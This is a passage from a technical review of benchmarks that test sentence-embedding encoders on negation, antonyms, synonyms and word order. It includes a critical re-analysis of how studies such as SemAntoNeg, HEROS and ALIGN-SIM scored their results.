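InferSent had the opposite pattern, with 0.947 for synonyms and 0.886 for negations. Its lead was even larger when two different negations had to be closer to each other than to the original sentence. "A girl isn't cutting butter" and "There is no girl cutting butter" are each one edit from the original but two edits from each other, so an encoder that follows the wording will place the original between them and fail. InferSent's average cosine was 0.92 between the two negations, and 0.85 and 0.88 between each negation and the original. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its training on entailment data, where such negations are common.

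All five encoders did badly on embedded clauses, but this set is weak evidence against them because it is doubtful that the extracted clause should be closer to the original sentence than the negated version is. "Octel said the purchase was expected" doesn't imply that the purchase was expected, because Octel may have been lying. And a negated version that still mentions Octel, the purchase and the expectation is arguably more related to the original than a clause that leaves Octel out.

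### Why averages must fail the order tests

The zeros in the last two rows come entirely from the pooling, so better word vectors would not raise these scores. Because an average ignores word order, the reordered sentence has the same embedding as the original, and their cosine is 1. A paraphrase cannot score higher than that. The same holds for the other means in p-means. A power mean raises each coordinate to the power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root, and none of those steps depends on word order.

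Swapping the subject and object gave a GloVe cosine of 0.9996 instead of 1, so some words must also have changed slightly, perhaps from "he" to "him".

Sent2Vec has vectors for word sequences, so in principle it can register word order, but inversion around a pivot leaves most sequences intact. For example, "A dog is running on concrete and is holding a blue ball" becomes "concrete and is holding a blue ball a dog is running on". The inverted sentence keeps ten of the original's eleven pairs of adjacent words, losing "on concrete" and gaining "ball a". The average cosine for these foils rounds to 1.

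### Why SkipThought passed one order test and failed the other

SkipThought passed all but one of the 623 triplets with inverted sentences, yet only 21 of the 445 with subject and object swapped. Its design makes both results understandable. The network processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a hidden state *h*, and the state after the last word serves as the sentence embedding. Kiros and colleagues give the update as

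$$h^{t}=(1-z^{t})\odot h^{t-1}+z^{t}\odot\bar{h}^{t}$$

Here *h̄*ᵗ is the proposed new state, which depends on the current word and the previous state, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The gate *z*ᵗ has a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, which sets how much of the old state is replaced by the new one. An early word's contribution is multiplied by 1 − *z* at every later step. The network can learn to keep some of it by holding *z* near 0, but the last few words will usually have the most influence.

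Inversion around a pivot changes how a sentence ends. The sentence about the dog now ends oddly, with "is running on" instead of "a blue ball". With SkipThought, such foils had an average cosine of only 0.40 with the original, compared with 0.90 for the paraphrases, which Zhu and colleagues had selected for their similar structure.

A subject-object swap leaves the end of the sentence unchanged. "Matilda encouraged Sophia to compete in a match" and "Sophia encouraged Matilda to compete in a match" have the same words in six of eight positions, including the last five. The average cosine was 0.96 for these swaps and 0.83 for the passives, which change the grammar and, in the published example, leave out a person. So SkipThought responds to the surface arrangement of words. That alone can produce both scores, so the 99.84% is not evidence that SkipThought represents who did what to whom.

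The embedded clauses support this explanation. SkipThought passed 36.90% of the triplets when the clause came last, as in "Copperweld said it doesn't expect a protracted strike", but 0.75% when it came first, as in "'We made our own decision,' he said". The paper also gives average cosines of 0.80 and 0.27 for the two types. It describes them as similarities between the sentence and its negation, but that must be a slip, because both are below the overall average for negations, 0.84. They fit the overall average for clauses, 0.55. A clause that shares the sentence's ending therefore scored about three times as high as one that shares its beginning.

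The accuracies on the subject-object set come from comparing the original sentence with a passive, which changes the wording, and with a swapped sentence, which keeps it. Using the passive as the reference sentence is fairer, because it shares the same words with the original as with the swapped sentence, so word overlap cannot favor either one. In this comparison, neither encoder placed the passive clearly closer to the original, which has the same meaning. SkipThought's average cosine for the passive was only slightly higher with the original (0.834) than with the swapped sentence (0.823), and InferSent's was lower with the original (0.937) than with the swapped sentence (0.941).

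Kiros and colleagues had already published an example of this weakness. They trained a small model on SkipThought embeddings to predict human ratings of relatedness from 1 to 5. People gave "A person is performing tricks on a motorcycle" and "The performer is tricking a person on a motorcycle" an average of 2.6, but the model predicted 4.4. For another pair, in which one sentence was the passive form of the other, people gave a rating of 5 and the model predicted 4.9. Training on ratings apparently helped with the passive but not with the change of roles.

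### SemAntoNeg: two changes that cancel out

SemAntoNeg tests whether an encoder captures that a "not" and an antonym cancel out. Vahtola and colleagues started from 1.5 million paraphrase pairs from film subtitles and filtered them to 1,317 sentences that contain "not" and an adjective. They looked up an antonym for each adjective in WordNet, generated the other versions of each sentence, corrected the grammar by hand and removed false opposites such as "hungry" and "thirsty". This left 788 groups of four sentences. Each sentence in a group serves once as the input, with the other three as candidates, giving 3,152 items.

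One complete group looks like this:

| Input | Right answer | Wrong, same adjective | Wrong, same number of "not"s |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm guilty. | I'm not innocent. | I'm not guilty. | I'm innocent. |
| I'm not guilty. | I'm innocent. | I'm guilty. | I'm not innocent. |
| I'm innocent. | I'm not guilty. | I'm not innocent. | I'm guilty. |
| I'm not innocent. | I'm guilty. | I'm innocent. | I'm not guilty. |

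A program that only counts negation words would always be wrong if it picked the candidate with the same count as the input. If it picked one with a different count, two candidates would remain. For "I'm guilty", these are "I'm not innocent" and "I'm not guilty". Both have one negation word, so the program would also have to use the adjectives to tell them apart.

A slightly more complex rule solves the test without using the meaning of any word. The right answer always differs from the input in both the adjective and the presence of "not", so a program could choose the candidate with both changes. Vahtola and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against training on the data. The rule matters less for an encoder that wasn't trained on the test data, because shared words usually raise cosine similarity and the right answer shares the fewest words with the input.

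The researchers tested 114 publicly available encoders in the Sentence-BERT family. Random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time. The ranges below are for encoders grouped by their last round of training.

| Training | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment data | 66.6 | 93.6 |
| Human similarity ratings | 58.7 | 83.3 |
| General-purpose encoders | 1.9 | 81.2 |
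| Paraphrases | 0.03 | 79.9 |
| Search queries from the MS MARCO collection | 0.0 | 4.3 |

Encoders that score near zero are making a consistent error rather than guessing. The weak paraphrase encoders nearly always chose the candidate with the same adjective, so they matched "I'm guilty" with "I'm not guilty". Vahtola and colleagues suggest that these encoders do poorly because paraphrase collections mostly teach synonyms, whereas entailment data contain many negations. The amount of data also seems to matter. Two versions of the same small RoBERTa model, both trained on paraphrases, scored 19.4% and 68.4%, and the better one had many more training examples.

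Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test. The twelve best encoders all failed on the same 105 items, and 70 of those use "possible" and "actual" as opposites, as in "No, that's actual" for "No, that's not possible". Another 17 use "same" and "other". The test also uses a few words much more than others. It has 209 adjectives, but "good" alone appears in more than 270 inputs, so handling "good" and "bad" correctly raises an encoder's score a lot.

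On average, later encoders scored higher than the general-purpose encoders of 2022, but none beat the best older encoder. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, ran SemAntoNeg on eight newer encoders with up to 560 million parameters, which scored between 47% and 69%. Three encoders built on large language models scored 55%, 59% and 82%. The highest score, 93.6%, came from a RoBERTa model specialized only for entailment. Cao also repeated two of the 2022 measurements and got almost the same results, for example 31.3% compared with the original 31.9%.

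### HEROS: six small changes to the same sentence

HEROS covers more kinds of change. Chiang and colleagues selected 1,000 comments from Reddit and chose one verb or adjective in each. They then made six new versions of every comment, for 6,000 pairs in total. For "And that is why it is (or was) illegal", the versions are:

- Synonym: "illegal" becomes "illegitimate".
- Antonym: "illegal" becomes "legal".
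- Random word: "illegal" becomes "here". BERT supplied a word that fits the gap, and the researchers filtered out words close in meaning to the original, as well as antonyms.
- Typo: "illegal" becomes "illiegal".
- Negated main verb: "that is not why it is (or was) illegal".
- Negated target word: "that is why it is (or was) not illegal".

The researchers chose the synonyms and antonyms by hand, using four dictionaries, which took 72 hours. This avoids most of the wrong senses that automatic replacement from WordNet produces, but some choices are still debatable because, for example, something can be illegitimate without being illegal.

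HEROS has no right answers, so the researchers compared each encoder's average similarity across the six kinds of change. To put 60 encoders on one scale, they measured each encoder's average cosine on 250,000 pairs of unrelated comments and used it as a baseline. They then converted every cosine to a fraction of the distance from that baseline to 1, so unrelated comments average 0. The conversion never changes the order of two averages from the same encoder, so it can't affect a finding such as "this encoder puts negations closer than synonyms". Comparisons between encoders are less secure because they depend on the conversion, which aligns the scales only at 0 and 1. The same score in between can reflect different degrees of similarity in different encoders.

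The clearest result comes from encoders with the same network but different training. Sentence-BERT's public collection includes several versions of MPNet, a transformer about the size of BERT. Vahtola and colleagues tested three of the versions used with HEROS, so their scores can be compared with the HEROS similarities.

| Training of MPNet | Synonym | Typo | Antonym | Random word | Negated main verb | Negated target word | SemAntoNeg (%) |
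|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with their answers | 0.934 | 0.879 | 0.870 | 0.838 | 0.947 | 0.955 | 18.0 |
| Paraphrases, including entailment data | 0.934 | 0.848 | 0.727 | 0.809 | 0.707 | 0.741 | 76.1 |
| 1.17 billion pairs of many kinds | 0.923 | 0.850 | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.897 | 0.917 | 31.9 |

The synonym column hardly changes, while similarity to the negated sentence ranges from 0.707 to 0.947. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data. The answer to a question can be either a negated or a positive sentence, so training on questions and answers does little to teach the network to separate them. In entailment data, a negated sentence is often a contradiction and serves as a hard negative. Entailment data made up only 0.24% of the training data for the version trained on 1.17 billion pairs.

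The antonym and random-word columns show that the versions measure similarity differently. Replacing "illegal" with "legal" keeps the sentence on topic, but replacing it with "here" does not. The version trained on questions and answers places the antonym sentence closer to the original, as expected of an encoder that measures relatedness. The paraphrase version places the random-word sentence closer, because an antonym creates a contradiction and a random word often doesn't.

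Training had the same effect on SimCSE. The unsupervised BERT version scored 0.906 for synonyms and 0.915 for negated main verbs, so it placed the negation slightly closer than the synonym. After training on entailment data, the scores were 0.940 and 0.778. Averaged GloVe vectors, the only encoder in the study that isn't a transformer, scored 0.861 and 0.988, which is consistent with the failure Zhu and colleagues had found five years earlier.

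Comparing one encoder before and after further training gives stronger evidence than comparing separate encoders, which often differ in more than their training data. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trained the MPNet version from the last row of the table on 248,000 more triplets with negations as foils. Its cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39.

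Training data don't fully explain the results, though. Three models from the MiniLM family of small transformers had the same paraphrase training, but for negated main verbs the twelve-layer version scored 0.771, the six-layer version 0.812 and the three-layer version 0.901, which was higher than its 0.894 for synonyms. On SemAntoNeg, the three scored 55.9%, 43.3% and 0.03%. The number of layers is a more likely cause than the one Chiang and colleagues suspect, which is that the smallest model has too few parameters and too short an embedding. All three models produce embeddings of 384 numbers, and an even smaller model from another family (ALBERT, with 11 million parameters against 17 million) scored 0.745 after the same training.

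How encoders handle typos also depends on their size. Among encoders built on T5, a language model from Google, similarity to the misspelled sentence rose from 0.910 in the smallest version to 0.954 in the largest, while similarity to the synonym version stayed at about 0.94. The largest version therefore places "illiegal" closer to "illegal" than it places a real synonym, which seems right.

Almost every encoder rated a sentence with a negated main verb as less similar to the original than one with the target word negated. At least part of this difference must come from which words the two negations add or remove, because averaged GloVe vectors show the same pattern (0.988 for the main verb and 0.992 for the target word) and contain no information about sentence structure. Chiang and colleagues' inference that encoders represent the verb's place in that structure therefore needs more caution.

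### How far a result on one contrast carries

An encoder's success on one contrast often does not predict how it will order sentences on a similar one. InferSent separated negations from synonyms in 91% of triplets, but it did poorly in *Sentence Analogies* (Zhu and de Melo, 2020), which tested whether the difference between two embeddings carries over to another pair. Encoders had to complete analogies such as "The man is heaving barbells" is to "The man is lifting barbells" as a third sentence is to one of six candidates. The correct candidate follows from the third sentence, and the other five are corrupted versions of the correct one, including a negated version. Two releases of InferSent chose correctly in 22% and 13% of cases, with chance at about 17%. SkipThought, which was weaker than InferSent on negation in 2018, reached 73%. Encoders trained on entailment data tended to pick the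 negated candidate.

The contrast between tests is even sharper for LaBSE, an encoder trained to match sentences with their translations. It scored 11.7% on SemAntoNeg but ranked at or near the top of a group of multilingual encoders in *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026). Each *ALEE* triplet starts from a sentence in another language, and the encoder has to score the English original above an English version with a negation, an antonym, swapped roles or a more general word. LaBSE was trained to find correct translations, but the right answer in SemAntoNeg is a roundabout paraphrase, which translation data rarely contain.

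A high score on negated antonyms also doesn't imply that a model recognizes paraphrases well in general. According to Vahtola and colleagues, the BERT model that reached 87.4% on SemAntoNeg after training on entailment data got 75.9% on a standard collection of paraphrases from news articles. The best specialized models exceed 90% on that collection.

The wording of the test sentences also limits the results. A foil made by adding "not" keeps every word of the original, while a synonym substitution changes at least one word and a free paraphrase changes much more. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) argues that this difference in word overlap makes encoders seem less sensitive to negation than they are.

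The old scores are also a poor guide to current encoders. All five encoders in the 2018 study average word vectors or use a recurrent network, so their near-zero scores on swapped roles cannot be assumed to hold for transformers. But Michail and colleagues found that recent encoders with fewer than 600 million parameters still do worse on swapped roles and antonyms than on negation, and that none of them passes every triplet. Newer and larger models are not reliably better on other contrasts. On triplets that test whether statements agree with an ontology, a formal description of how concepts relate, *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) reports 73.9% for the smallest Qwen3 embedding model, 38.8% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 21.7% for an encoder with eight billion parameters.

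## Test batteries that apply several criteria to the same encoders

Tests of single contrasts differ in their sentences and often in their encoders, so they rarely show whether an encoder that handles negation well also handles synonyms and word order. A battery runs several tests on the same encoders, with sentences from the same sources. Mahajan and colleagues published one with four criteria in 2023 and a larger one, *ALIGN-SIM*, with five in 2024.

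Both studies concluded that no encoder met every criterion, and the antonym and word-order results support this reasonably well. The other three *ALIGN-SIM* scores depend heavily on each encoder's random-pair baseline, and most of the reported gap between older encoders and text-generating models disappears after proper correction for it.

### The criteria and the sentences

In the table, *x* is an original sentence, *p* is its paraphrase, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are two unrelated sentences. As before, *s* is cosine similarity and ε is the margin.

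| Criterion in *ALIGN-SIM* | Requirement | Source of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distinction | *s*(*x*, *p*) − *s*(*r*₁, *r*₂) > ε | QQP, PAWS-Wiki, MRPC |
| Synonym replacement | *s*(*x*, synonym version) is high | The same three, with one, two or three words replaced |
| Antonym replacement | *s*(*x*, *p*) − *s*(*x*, antonym version) > ε | The same three, with one word replaced |
| Paraphrase without negation | *s*(*x*, *p*) is high, where *x* contains a negation and *p* does not | AFIN |
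| Sentence jumbling | *s*(*x*, *p*) − *s*(*x*, scrambled version) > ε | The same three, with one, two or three pairs of words swapped |

The QQP, MRPC and PAWS-Wiki collections come from Quora, news articles and Wikipedia, respectively. For the synonym, antonym and scrambling tests, the researchers sampled about 3,500 single sentences. AFIN has about 150,000 pairs, each with a negated sentence and an affirmative interpretation of it.

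The 2023 study had no negation criterion. Its version of the first criterion was also harder to meet, because it compared paraphrases with pairs that annotators had marked as different in meaning, and many of those pairs were closely related. Unrelated pairs were only an alternative comparison.

### Four criteria and five encoders

The 2023 study tested Sentence-BERT, the Universal Sentence Encoder, LASER, InferSent and Doc2Vec. The researchers used the first four as published and trained Doc2Vec themselves. Doc2Vec, introduced in 2014, learns a separate vector for each text.

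On Quora questions, Sentence-BERT separated duplicates from related questions best, with a lead of 0.31. On news sentences its lead shrank to 0.15 (0.83 against 0.68), which was still the largest. On PAWS-Wiki, where both kinds of pair share most of their words, the lead nearly vanished:

| Encoder | Paraphrases | Different meaning, similar words | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
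| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| LASER | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| InferSent | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Doc2Vec | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

On PAWS-Wiki, Sentence-BERT's lead is 0.96 against unrelated sentences but only 0.01 against sentences with similar words and a different meaning. *ALIGN-SIM* kept only the comparison with unrelated sentences, so its first criterion tests little more than whether an encoder can recognize a change of topic.

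Even a trained classifier had trouble detecting differences in meaning between PAWS sentences, so the difficulty of PAWS doesn't come only from cosine similarity. In *A Comparative Study of Sentence Embedding Models' Sensitivity to Syntactic and Lexical Text Modifications*, Karimi, Pirgazi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on pairs of embeddings from eight encoders. With the best encoder, the classifier was right on 89.4% of Quora pairs but only 65.1% of PAWS pairs.

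Mahajan and colleagues judged LASER the best encoder for synonym replacement. With one word replaced in a Quora question, LASER had the highest average cosine similarity (0.948), followed by InferSent (0.938), Sentence-BERT (0.916), the Universal Sentence Encoder (0.895) and Doc2Vec (0.684). With three words replaced, LASER's average fell to 0.879 and Sentence-BERT's to 0.791.

This ranking does not account for each encoder's baseline, the average similarity it gives unrelated Quora questions. LASER's baseline is 0.50, so its score of 0.948 is 90% of the way from baseline to 1. Sentence-BERT's baseline is 0.03, so its score of 0.916 is 91% of the way. By this measure, Sentence-BERT moves from third place to first and InferSent from second to fourth, although the top two are too close to rank.

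For antonyms, the study reports no averages or percentages, only plots of how many sentences passed at margins from −0.3 to 0.3. The researchers describe these as cumulative histograms that lean to the left. A sentence that passes at one margin also passes at every smaller margin, so the count can only fall from left to right, and the lean alone is not evidence of failure. But few sentences passed at a margin of zero, and for most sentences the paraphrase scored up to 0.3 lower than the antonym version.

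Doc2Vec was the exception, especially on PAWS-Wiki, and the researchers could not explain why. Its embeddings may be noisy. Replacing a single word with a synonym lowered Doc2Vec's average cosine on PAWS-Wiki to 0.77, while the other four encoders stayed at 0.95 or higher. If small edits move an embedding that much regardless of meaning, many antonym versions will end up further from the original sentence than the paraphrase is, just by chance.

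The antonym criterion also favors the foil, which keeps all but one of the original words. On Quora questions, Sentence-BERT gave paraphrases a lower average similarity (0.87) than versions with one synonym (0.916), so it could pass only if an antonym moved the embedding considerably more than a synonym did. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* found that reversing a statement moved the embedding less than restating it in all 180 uncontrolled comparisons, but more in 29 of the 36 that controlled for word overlap. PAWS-Wiki makes the antonym test fairer because its paraphrases keep most of the original words. Sentence-BERT, LASER, InferSent and the Universal Sentence Encoder still failed the test on PAWS-Wiki, so word overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result.

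The scrambling test gave similar plots. For all five encoders, most scrambled sentences scored higher than the paraphrase, even after three swaps. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to training that doesn't force an encoder to represent word order.

### Five criteria and thirteen encoders

*ALIGN-SIM* replaced Doc2Vec with SimCSE and added eight encoders that the researchers call LLM-induced. Seven are text-generating models: LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral, OLMo, OpenELM, GPT-Neo and Bloom. The researchers averaged the token vectors in the last layer of each. The eighth is OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which the study lists as GPT-3, although OpenAI built it to produce embeddings.

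The seven text-generating models were not trained as encoders. Averaging their token vectors without a prompt also works poorly, as Lin and colleagues later showed for LLaMA-2. The results therefore describe raw hidden states and are a poor guide to embedding models built by adding contrastive training to a text-generating model.

This study also uses the name "Sentence-BERT" for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small six-layer encoder from the same software library, rather than for the 2019 model based on BERT.

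Sentence-BERT, the Universal Sentence Encoder and SimCSE had the best published scores on semantic distinction, synonyms and paraphrases without negation. LASER and InferSent scored below several text-generating models on all three. Some text-generating models also did better than the older encoders on scrambled sentences. Most of the thirteen models had high accuracy on SentEval's downstream tasks, but none met all five criteria. The researchers set no pass mark for synonyms or negation, so whether a model met those two criteria is a matter of judgment.

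### Why 60% does not mean that 40% failed

For semantic distinction, *ALIGN-SIM* reports the percentage of samples that satisfy the criterion, averaged across different margins. On Quora questions, Sentence-BERT scored 91.1% and ada-002 scored 60.5%. Because of this averaging, ada-002's score does not necessarily mean that it got about four in ten comparisons wrong.

The published averages suggest something else. Suppose a paraphrase pair scores *d* higher than an unrelated pair, and the tester tries every margin from −1 to 1. The comparison passes at every margin below *d*, which is this share of the range:

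$$\frac{d-(-1)}{1-(-1)}=\frac{1+d}{2}$$

With *d* = 0.2, the comparison passes at every margin from −1 up to 0.2. That is 1.2 out of a range of 2, or 60%. Averaging over all comparisons gives (1 + the average lead)/2. The study doesn't specify the range of margins, but this formula reproduces all 39 of its cosine-based percentages to within half a percentage point. Four of them, for Quora questions, are:

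| Encoder | Paraphrases | Unrelated | Average lead | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.866 | 0.042 | 0.823 | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.882 | 0.549 | 0.333 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| ada-002 | 0.950 | 0.739 | 0.211 | 60.6% | 60.5% |
| Bloom | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 50.2% | 50.1% |

The percentages are therefore almost certainly average leads on a different scale. An encoder that rated every paraphrase pair exactly 0.2 more similar than every unrelated pair would make no mistakes but score 60%. We can't tell from ada-002's score whether it got no comparisons wrong or many.

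An encoder with a high baseline also cannot score well. Bloom gives unrelated questions an average similarity of 0.995, so its average lead could not exceed 0.005, and its score could not exceed 50.3%. Dividing the average lead by the largest lead that the baseline allows gives a fairer comparison. The results are 86% for Sentence-BERT, 81% for both ada-002 and the Universal Sentence Encoder, and 74% for LLaMA-2. By the published score, the Universal Sentence Encoder (85.4%) was 25 points ahead of ada-002.

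*ALIGN-SIM* also reports a version of the criterion based on normalized Euclidean distance, but this provides little independent evidence. For unrelated Quora questions, the average distance is within 0.01 of (1 − average cosine)/2 for 11 of the 13 encoders, all except LASER and InferSent.

### A ceiling on the synonym and negation scores

The *ALIGN-SIM* scores for synonyms and negation include the factor 1 − *r*, where *r* is the encoder's average baseline across the three collections, so even identical sentences cannot score above 1 − *r*.

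An encoder with a baseline of 0.75 and an average synonym cosine of 0.95, both close to ada-002's values, scores 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.24 out of a possible 0.25. The same cosine is (0.95 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.80 of the way from the baseline to 1.

Dividing each published score by 1 − *r* recovers the original cosine, and the scores can then be recalculated. The table shows the results for Quora questions with one synonym.

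| Encoder | Baseline | Highest possible score | Published score | Recovered cosine | Share of distance from baseline to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.842 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.812 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimCSE | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.628 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| OLMo | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.524 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.468 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
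| LLaMA-2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.442 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.413 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| LASER | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.412 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| InferSent | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.310 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.274 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| ada-002 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.257 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| OpenELM | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.218 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Bloom is missing because its published score, 0.005, has too few digits for the calculation. Rounding could change the values in the last column by about 0.01. The recovered cosines for LASER, InferSent and the Universal Sentence Encoder are within 0.005 of those in the 2023 study, which supports the method.

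The published scores range from 0.218 to 0.842 and correlate almost perfectly with the baselines. The recalculated scores range from 0.82 to 0.90 and show no clear difference between older encoders and text-generating models. Mahajan and colleagues note that all the text-generating models scored below 0.55 and conclude that most failed the criterion, but none of them could have scored above 0.57.

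The same problem affects the negation criterion. The highest published scores are 0.757 for Sentence-BERT, 0.693 for the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.58 for SimCSE, while ada-002 came eleventh with 0.260. Its score corresponds to a cosine of about 0.98, which is roughly 90% of the distance from its baseline to 1, compared with 79% for Sentence-BERT. Recalculating the scores this way moves ada-002 to first place. This result is less certain than the one for synonyms because the baselines come from the other three collections, and unrelated AFIN sentences may have different cosines.

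A high score on this criterion is also only weak evidence that an encoder represents negation. The criterion has no foils, so an encoder could score well by giving similar embeddings to any two sentences about the same thing. SemAntoNeg prevents this by including foils.

The adjusted distance scores for these two criteria have a different fault. With the adjustment the paper describes, no encoder in the study could score below 0.52. The eight LLM-induced encoders' negation scores, from 0.73 to 0.997, are consistent with this. But the five older encoders scored between 0.026 and 0.053, so the researchers must have calculated the two groups' scores differently. This undermines their suggestion, based on these scores, that SimCSE's vector lengths make it better than Sentence-BERT for negated sentences.

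### Antonyms and scrambled sentences in *ALIGN-SIM*

The antonym and scrambling criteria are more trustworthy because they don't use the adjustment. They compare two cosines from the same encoder, and the baseline doesn't affect whether the paraphrase or the foil scores higher. The study again presents only histograms, without the percentage of sentences each encoder ordered correctly.

For antonyms, all five older encoders usually scored the antonym version higher than the paraphrase, as in 2023, and most of the text-generating models did no better. On Quora questions, only LLaMA-2 partly separated the two. LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and OLMo had a small advantage on the other two collections.

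The size of the differences is harder to interpret. Mahajan and colleagues rank Bloom last among the text-generating models because nearly all its differences are close to zero. But Bloom's average cosine for unrelated sentences is already 0.995, which leaves little room for larger differences. A lead of 0.001 might be meaningful for Bloom, but it would be invisible in a histogram that covers differences from −0.3 to 0.3.

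Scrambled word order produced the clearest difference between the two groups. After one swap, the older encoders placed most scrambled sentences closer to the original than the paraphrase was. LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and OLMo did better, and LLaMA-2's advantage grew with two and three swaps. The researchers suggest that learning to predict the next word makes these models more sensitive to word order.

That explanation is plausible, but the study can't isolate it. The text-generating models also differ from the older encoders in size and amount of training text, and seven of the eight lack the contrastive training that teaches an encoder to ignore differences in wording. An encoder can also react to scrambled words without representing who did what to whom, as SkipThought's results on inverted and swapped sentences had shown.

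### The same changes measured as angles

Mahajan and colleagues returned to these questions in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, this time using sentences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote around 1,200 given words, called anchor words. For synonyms, antonyms and negation, each word had two sentences, an original and a changed version. For the other kinds of change, each had five, usually an original and four variants.

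The study reports angles instead of cosines, so a larger number means the embedding moved further. The caption of the main table reverses the meaning of its arrows, but according to the text, angles should be small for synonyms, passives and paraphrases, and larger for antonyms, negation and scrambling.

These are the average angles between whole-sentence embeddings, in degrees:

| Encoder | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Passive | Paraphrase | Scrambled | Same word, other sense |
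|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 18.13 | 27.21 | 38.48 | 25.12 | 42.59 | 19.45 | 75.49 |
| SimCSE | 9.39 | 21.00 | 26.75 | 15.51 | 26.16 | 15.03 | 57.81 |
| LLaMA-3 | 12.40 | 17.04 | 21.84 | 27.09 | 27.17 | 38.32 | 52.49 |
| LLaMA-2 | 12.94 | 16.76 | 22.80 | 27.94 | 26.44 | 51.89 | 48.16 |
| Mistral | 11.15 | 14.87 | 19.70 | 24.01 | 25.88 | 27.91 | 41.95 |
| OLMo | 13.78 | 18.66 | 24.50 | 31.10 | 31.16 | 34.68 | 55.07 |
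| OpenELM | 8.58 | 9.88 | 13.01 | 15.53 | 20.05 | – | 28.77 |

The table omits OpenELM's result for scrambled sentences because all three published figures are identical to those for passives, which looks like a copying error.

Every encoder's embeddings moved further for antonyms than for synonyms. The shift was 124% larger for SimCSE, 50% larger for Sentence-BERT and 15% larger for OpenELM. The study's text gives about 50% for SimCSE, which doesn't match its table. These results are some evidence that the embeddings reflect opposite meanings, but weaker evidence than a triplet test would give, because the synonym and antonym versions come from different original sentences. If the antonym sentences were shorter, for example, changing one word would have had a larger effect.

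Negation moved every embedding further than an antonym did. Some of this difference may come from the instructions for generating the sentences, since one of their examples changes an adjective as well as adding "not".

The last column helps to put the angles on a common scale. It compares sentences that use the anchor word in different senses, such as a river bank and a savings bank, and usually have little else in common. For OpenELM, even these sentences are only 28.77° apart. Its antonym angle of 9.88° is 34% of that, and the other encoders' antonym angles are 32% to 36% of their own last-column angles. OpenELM's small antonym angle is therefore little evidence of how it handles antonyms in particular, because all its angles are small.

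Scale also matters for synonyms. OpenELM has the smallest synonym angle, 8.58°, which the researchers count in its favor, but that angle is 30% of its value in the last column, the largest ratio of any encoder. SimCSE has the smallest ratio, 16%, and its combination of a small shift for synonyms and a normal one for antonyms is the best result in the study.

Paraphrases moved every embedding further than antonyms did, which agrees with the antonym results in *ALIGN-SIM*. Changing a sentence to the passive keeps its meaning, so it should move the embedding less than an antonym does. It did for Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, but for all five text-generating models the passive moved the embedding further. For example, LLaMA-2's embedding moved 27.94° for a passive and 16.76° for an antonym.

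This casts doubt on the claim that LLaMA-2 is best at capturing word order. It moved an average of 51.89° for scrambled sentences, compared with 19.45° for Sentence-BERT, and the researchers treat the larger angle as better. But LLaMA-2 moved less, 48.16° on average, for a different sentence that used the anchor word in another sense. Together with the results for passives, this suggests that LLaMA-2 reacts strongly to any rearrangement, whether or not the meaning changes. The scrambled set also includes sentences with every word shuffled, a much larger change than the one to three swaps in *ALIGN-SIM*.

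The study also measured how far the anchor word's own vector moved. One measure is the angle between the word's vector in a sentence and its vector on its own, which the researchers expect to be large. LLaMA-2 had the largest angle, at 81.99° for synonyms and 78.15° for antonyms. Because the measure barely changes between the two, it cannot show how a model handles either of them.

Mahajan's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating Semantic and Contextual Alignment in Language Models*, covers both *ALIGN-SIM* and this study. Mahajan concludes that agreement with human expectations depends more on a model's design and training than on its size. The angles for SimCSE are consistent with this. But size, design and training all differ between the two groups of models, so these studies cannot show how much each one matters.

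### Tests of newer encoders

The public code for *ALIGN-SIM* works with any encoder on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Mahajan and colleagues provide test sentences in English and six other languages. However, their project page has no results for encoders newer than the original 13. The best evidence on newer encoders comes from studies that use similar sentence changes with different scoring.

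The nearest equivalent for sensitivity is *ALEE*, which uses role swaps instead of random scrambling. Michail and colleagues tested encoders as recent as Google's EmbeddingGemma and the fifth version of Jina's embedding models. An instruction-trained version of Multilingual E5 did best on two of the three text collections, and LaBSE did best on the third. Larger models built on text generators did no better than smaller encoders.

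*ALEE* also includes texts of several sentences, which the earlier batteries lack. Accuracy was about 15% to 16% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, even though the foil changed only one sentence in both. One sentence is a smaller part of a paragraph, so changing it probably moves the embedding less. Single-sentence tests may therefore overestimate how well encoders work in search engines and chatbots that embed whole passages.

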